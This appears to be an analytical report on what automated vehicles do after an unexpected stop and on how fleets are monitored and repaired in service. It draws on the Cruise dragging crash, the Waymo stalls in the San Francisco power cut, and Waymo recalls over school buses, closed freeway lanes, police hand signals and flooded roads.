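A car that has reached an MRC is not necessarily in the safest available place. Koopman (2024) makes this point about the older term, "minimal risk condition", in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and adds that SAE J3016, which defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

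Smith has argued for four years that J3016 should set a minimum standard for any such stop. If a car waiting for remote assistance pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks it should arguably count as Level 3, not Level 4. That classification would matter to a company that advertises a car as needing no human to take over.

The UN rules leave a similar gap for stops in unsafe places, as SAE had pointed out. In September 2026, Britain listed further open questions in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs: how to define an MRC, how to assess its risk, whether the automated feature should switch off afterwards, and what the car must record and the manufacturer must report.

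The paper gives five reasons for going to an MRC: a collision, a fault, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain (ODD), and a failed handover. No single rule for what the car does next would suit all five. A car that stopped because heavy rain took it outside its ODD could reasonably drive on when the rain ends, but a car that has just hit something should stay where it is until somebody has checked around and under it.

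### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was driving through a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian had entered the crossing ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane. The sequence below comes from Exponent's analysis for Cruise.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
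| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane while the robotaxi is still 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels puts the car in a degraded state |
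| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have investigated the impact before driving on.

The car drove on because its software had incorrectly located the woman it hit. Just before impact, the lidars used for collision detection could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and treated the impact as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a map error made the software reject its position.

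Better classification would not have prevented this, because the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman regards the case as a functional insufficiency, and criticises the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting something its software treated as a possible person. His criticism is broader than Exponent's root cause, which was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact. Locating the impact correctly would prevent a repeat of this crash, but a rule against moving after such a collision would also cover other errors about where a person is.

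Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One operator later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing bumps. Remote staff can also make mistakes. Cruise first rated the crash as minor because its remote assistance centre had called it a "minor collision".

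Dragging a trapped person is so much worse than blocking a lane that the threshold for moving again should probably be very strict. Suppose a developer judges that dragging a person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for half a minute. The car should then move without waiting only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below 1 in 100,000. If the sensors do not cover the space under the car, their data cannot show that the chance is that low.

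The alarm that ended the drag responded to an accumulated difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the others, not to the presence of a person. Without the alarm, according to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). In ordinary driving, a wheel can slip on gravel or wet leaves, so a monitor has to tolerate some slip. Immediately after a collision, the same slip is much stronger evidence that someone is trapped. A developer could use a more sensitive threshold for that period and stop the car at the first slip, which in this case came two seconds earlier.

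The response after the stop also went badly. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander called them instead. Firefighters then used the car's connection to ask the remote staff to keep it still. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise relied on a video, which connection problems disrupted, and did not point out the dragging. Its first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, found no proof that anybody intended to mislead the regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. NHTSA has since listed post-crash behaviour as a possible chapter of its new voluntary guidance.

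### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may request confirmation from a remote helper. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog of requests formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

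*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some of these cars may have been stuck in traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably counted each stoppage as a different car, when one car could have stopped several times.

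SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In at least one case, emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching a Waymo representative, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

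*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks. Smith speculated soon afterwards that the cars might have lost contact with their helpers. Waymo's explanation of a backlog implies that many requests got through, but lost connections may have added to the delays. In Fortune (2025), Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent failure of the cars' software. The distinction is useful, although the software did decide when to ask for help and where to wait for it.

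Waymo paused its service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Its cars can now receive information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions without asking remote staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity.

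### How many cars may need help at once

A remote-help system that works every day can still fail within minutes. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 10 remote helpers, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On a normal day, each car requests help once every 10 hours, so the fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which a single helper could just about handle.

During a power cut, each car might request help after every 30 minutes of driving. The helpers can give 1,200 answers an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets one every 50 minutes on average. It drives for 30 of those minutes and waits for the other 20, so about 400 cars are standing still at any moment.

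If the cars asked half as often, the fleet would make about 1,000 requests an hour. The 10 helpers could keep up, and the average wait would fall from 20 minutes to a few seconds. Waymo's change to its cars could therefore matter more than a few extra helpers. The drawback is that a person no longer checks the car's judgement at those junctions. Waymo's account does not include how often a helper's answer differed from what the car would have done, which is needed to weigh that drawback.

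When developers set the threshold for requesting help, they therefore have to consider the number of false alarms per car and also estimate how many cars would request help at the same time during a power cut, flood or earthquake. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller power cuts. The same threshold became unsafe when the fleet was larger and a third of the city lost power.

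The order in which helpers answer matters too. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers could release several cars by freeing the right one first. If the queue treats each car separately, they might start with one that is still blocked.

What a car must do after an unexpected stop should depend on why it stopped. It should have to wait for a person after a collision, as in the Cruise crash, but have a way to clear the road without help if it stopped over a question about a traffic light. Requiring every car that stops unexpectedly to wait would have stranded even more cars in San Francisco.

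Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote operation. Britain's October 2026 paper suggests that the UN group might develop requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support does not arrive. An authority could test this by disconnecting a car from remote support in traffic and recording where it stops.

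## Failures found after release

After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed how its cars cross junctions where the traffic lights have lost power. In-service monitoring, in which the manufacturer watches the whole fleet for faults, repairs them and checks that the repairs work, should make such corrections routine. Waymo did this several times in 2025 and 2026, and checking the repairs seems to have been the hardest part.

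### The monitoring loop

In-service monitoring works as a loop with six steps:

1. **Record.** Each car stores its sensor data, the objects its software detected and what the car did.
2. **Detect.** Software and staff search the recordings for crashes, near misses, broken traffic rules and alarms from runtime monitors. Police citations, complaints and videos add events that the search missed.
3. **Report.** The company notifies the regulator of events that meet the reporting rules.
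4. **Find the cause.** Engineers replay the event, change one thing at a time, and look for the same mistake in other recordings.
5. **Act.** The company changes the software or narrows the operational design domain (ODD), so that its cars no longer meet the situation.
6. **Check the repair.** Engineers compare how often the car fails per encounter before and after the change, and look for new problems that the change has caused.

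Slow repairs are risky because every car in a fleet runs the same software. In the earlier example of 3,000 robotaxis, a fault that causes a dangerous error every 11 days across the fleet would cause about five more during an eight-week repair.

The loop can also miss a failure completely. If the software does not recognise a school bus, the car's log contains no record of passing one, and the company may learn of the failure only from an outsider.

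### School buses: violations after a repair

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo explained the cause in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car set off again.

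Waymo found the September event through its own field monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a repair outside its normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had the repair by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations but no collisions.

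According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a 22 September incident in Atlanta, and the Austin school district documented 19 incidents. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, which would have narrowed the ODD by time of day. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that the company would file a voluntary software recall.

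The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 cars, into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

One possible explanation is that the repair addressed only one of several causes. The recall concerned cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on. In an information request, NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly, to include passing a bus at any time while its stop arm is out. A car that never recognised the bus would break the same rule, and the November repair might not prevent that.

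The original fault was a wrong estimate of another road user's intentions. A runtime monitor could have caught it without any prediction by requiring the planned speed to stay at zero while the stop arm is out, though it would still have to detect the arm. Engineers might also have found the fault before release by running the new software on old recordings of school buses, because the feature had not caused this behaviour before August.

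### Warning signs before a crash

A company that counted only crashes would have missed the school bus fault. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which record harm after it has happened, while near misses and risky behaviour are leading indicators, which can give warning beforehand. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, by the British research company TRL, argues that a single measure based on crash statistics is not sufficient and that regulators need both kinds of indicator.

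In the European Commission's test of leading indicators, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving better than time to collision did, scoring 0.883 against 0.832 (guessing would score 0.5). Time to collision is the gap divided by how fast it is shrinking, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s is, at that rate, four seconds from collision.

The difference between the two scores is larger than it looks. Suppose each measure is normally distributed, with the same spread in crashes as in normal driving. A distance threshold that catches 80 percent of crashes would then also flag about 20 percent of normal driving, while a time-to-collision threshold that catches the same share of crashes would flag about 30 percent.

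The recordings come from SHRP2, which *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes as 34.5 million miles of commuter driving, recorded from when the driver turned the key until the engine was off. The full collection has about 2,000 crashes, including minor ones. If engineers divided it into one-mile stretches, the distance threshold would flag about 1,600 of the crashes and almost 7 million harmless stretches, or more than 4,000 for each crash flagged.

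Such a measure can still reveal a trend. If the share of flagged miles rises from 20 to 21 percent after a software release, and the fleet has driven a million miles, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Near-crashes also accumulate faster than crashes, with almost four for every crash in the Commission's data, so a company that counts them can notice a change sooner.

But the way researchers found the events limits what the scores can show. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* reports that an algorithm first searched the recordings for signs such as harsh acceleration, swerves and activated safety systems, and people then checked the video. The collection therefore probably under-represents dangerous driving that is smooth. A robotaxi that drives steadily into an empty lane closed for roadworks has no vehicle ahead and no need to brake, so it would score excellently on both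 measures.

### From the first freeway closures to the June recall

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in Phoenix, in which Waymo's cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

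On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active roadworks. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

The company identified two causes, which could occur separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For example, a car avoiding a lorry that is drifting towards it might treat a gap between two cones as the safer choice, although there may be workers behind them.

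Waymo decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Its 17 June filing with NHTSA described the repair only in general terms and promised an update. In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo said the new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone anyway.

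Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the cars had the new software by 29 June. The return may have been gradual, since *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it only on 29 July. The amended filing describes the changes but does not include test results or the number of closures that the repaired cars passed correctly.

### New entries and California's restriction

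Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which cites Waymo's later recall filing. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that crews had closed with cones.

Sources disagree on whether the last three entries happened before or after the update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, before the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 9 November for the last three entries in the recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, also places the Burlingame incident in the previous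 week. The later date is therefore more likely, so the update probably failed to prevent these entries.

The day after the Burlingame incident, California Highway Patrol cars were holding back all the traffic behind them on Interstate 280, a maneuver called a traffic break. A Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A department spokesman told KQED that the cars were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment. He added that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed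 the entries of 18 May.

The order became public on 17 November. By then Waymo had paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on other roads.

On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers wrote on 30 November that the company was still working on the final repair. Until that repair is ready, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

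Waymo emphasises that the autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries, and described them to reporters as "largely isolated incidents". It also points to its low overall crash rate, which is good evidence about crashes but doesn't reflect these entries, since none ended in a crash. The word "isolated" is harder to defend for 11 entries in 40 days, after a recall for much the same behaviour. To judge whether the failure is rare, one would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly.

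### Whether the June repair worked

The summer may have made the repair look more successful than it was. Waymo's first recall lists entries on three days in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. At the same rate, the 98 days from 25 June to the end of September would include about eight such days. The second recall's count starts on 1 October, so suppose there were none in those 98 days. The chance of that at the old rate would be about 1 in 2,300, which looks like strong evidence that the repair worked.

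But this calculation assumes that the cars encountered as many closures as before. If they encountered only a tenth as many during a gradual return, the expected number of days with an entry falls to about 0.8 and the chance of none rises to 46 percent, so a summer without entries would be very weak evidence of improvement.

Counting closures is a better test than counting days. If the old software entered 1 closure in 200, engineers would need 600 closures without an entry to be 95 percent confident that the new version does better. To show a tenfold improvement, they would need 6,000. The closures also need to vary, because 6,000 passes of one well-marked site would provide little evidence of how the software behaves when a crew has just begun putting out cones.

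The repair may have reduced the number of entries, but it did not solve the problem. Construction zones were a known hazard, and a car's sensors can usually detect cones. Waymo seems to have known too little about the many ways crews close a lane, and about when its planner would direct a car across the cones. More data can reduce this kind of ignorance, but not chance errors in a sensor.

A monitor that checked paths against a list of planned closures should have caught the Phoenix entries, if the list was accurate. For closures not on a list, a monitor could draw imaginary lines between neighbouring cones and reject any path that crosses one. It would need an exception for a car that must cross a line to avoid hitting somebody, and the June recall suggests this exception is difficult to get right. A monitor that checked only the distance to other vehicles would have approved the path into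 an empty lane.

The company could also use its fleet as a monitor. Groups of five, seven and three cars each entered closed roads within a single day. If each group entered at one site, the company could have prevented up to 12 of those 15 entries by closing the site to its other cars after the first entry. This would require detecting the first entry within minutes, and it would not protect the workers whom the first car endangered.

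The traffic break needs a different monitor because the car had to infer what the police intended from how they were driving. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A separate rule could forbid overtaking a police car that has its lights flashing and is slowing traffic.

### A police officer hidden for a moment

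On the same day as the new freeway recall, Waymo filed another recall covering junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A 12-metre bus passing at 5 m/s occludes an officer standing behind it for about 2.4 seconds. If the software deletes the officer from the environment model during that time, it may also delete the officer's instruction to wait.

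A monitor that checks consistency over time could catch this failure. It would store the officer's last instruction and reject any plan to drive on until the officer gives a new signal or the car can confirm that nobody is directing traffic any more. If the officer does not reappear within several seconds, the monitor returns "unknown", and the car should stay where it is and ask for remote assistance. Without this time limit, the car could wait indefinitely for an officer who has left.

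Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that the cars could therefore stay in service. Completing the update does not show that it works. Engineers could test it on a closed track by moving a bus between the car and a person giving signals, varying how long the bus hides the person.

### Water over the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove on. The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo first reported the defect to the agency on 1 May, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

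The car had detected the danger, so better detection of water would not have been enough. Water hides the road surface, and a car that can measure only the top of a puddle cannot determine its depth. The puddle can hide a hole or half a metre of water, much as a parked van can hide a child. The planner needed a cautious assumption about the depth, and slowing down was not enough.

On a road where cars travel at 40 mph, a monitor could have rejected every path through water of unknown depth, but it would have had to do so about 62 metres before the water. A car needs that distance to stop from 40 mph, assuming a half-second response and braking of 3 m/s² on a wet surface. A false alarm would also be more dangerous there than on a slow street, because a car that stops for a shallow puddle could be hit from behind.

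Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. As of the May filing, it was still developing the final remedy. The filing contains no evidence of how well the restrictions work, and they leave a gap because a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

### Narrowing the ODD as a remedy

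The main advantage of narrowing the ODD is speed. In the flood case, Waymo imposed its restrictions within a day, whereas its school bus repair took eight weeks to reach every car. Engineers can also keep cars away from the places where a fault occurs before they understand the fault. A software change can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses.

Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. A car can use its map to avoid freeways, and the company can confirm from position records that it did. But the company has to predict where floods will happen to avoid them. A ban on driving near school buses at loading times would fall in between, because schools publish timetables but buses run late.

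A restriction has drawbacks even when it works. A robotaxi that avoids the freeway spends longer on streets with pedestrians and cyclists, and passengers who no longer find the service useful may drive instead. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a few weeks while workers are at risk, but they are a reason to look for a permanent fix.

Keeping cars off freeways also limits the evidence about their software, because the fleet will record no entries into closed freeway lanes during the pause, however good or bad the software is. Waymo therefore plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist should intervene before the car reaches the cones, but engineers then can't see whether it would have entered the closed lane. They can estimate this by replaying the recording in simulation, and should count the event as a failure if they still can't tell.

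Before Waymo's cars return, California wants the company to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the department has given no timetable. Common tests may follow. NHTSA lists work zones and interactions with emergency responders as possible chapters of its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's plans for the next phase of its rules include priority vehicles, people who direct traffic, and leading indicators. The group responsible is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026.

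Until such tests exist, Waymo could return in stages. It might start on stretches of freeway with no planned roadwork, at hours when crews rarely close lanes, and add harder conditions only after the cars have safely handled a set number of closures with a specialist on board. If one car then entered a closed lane, the company would move the whole fleet back a stage.
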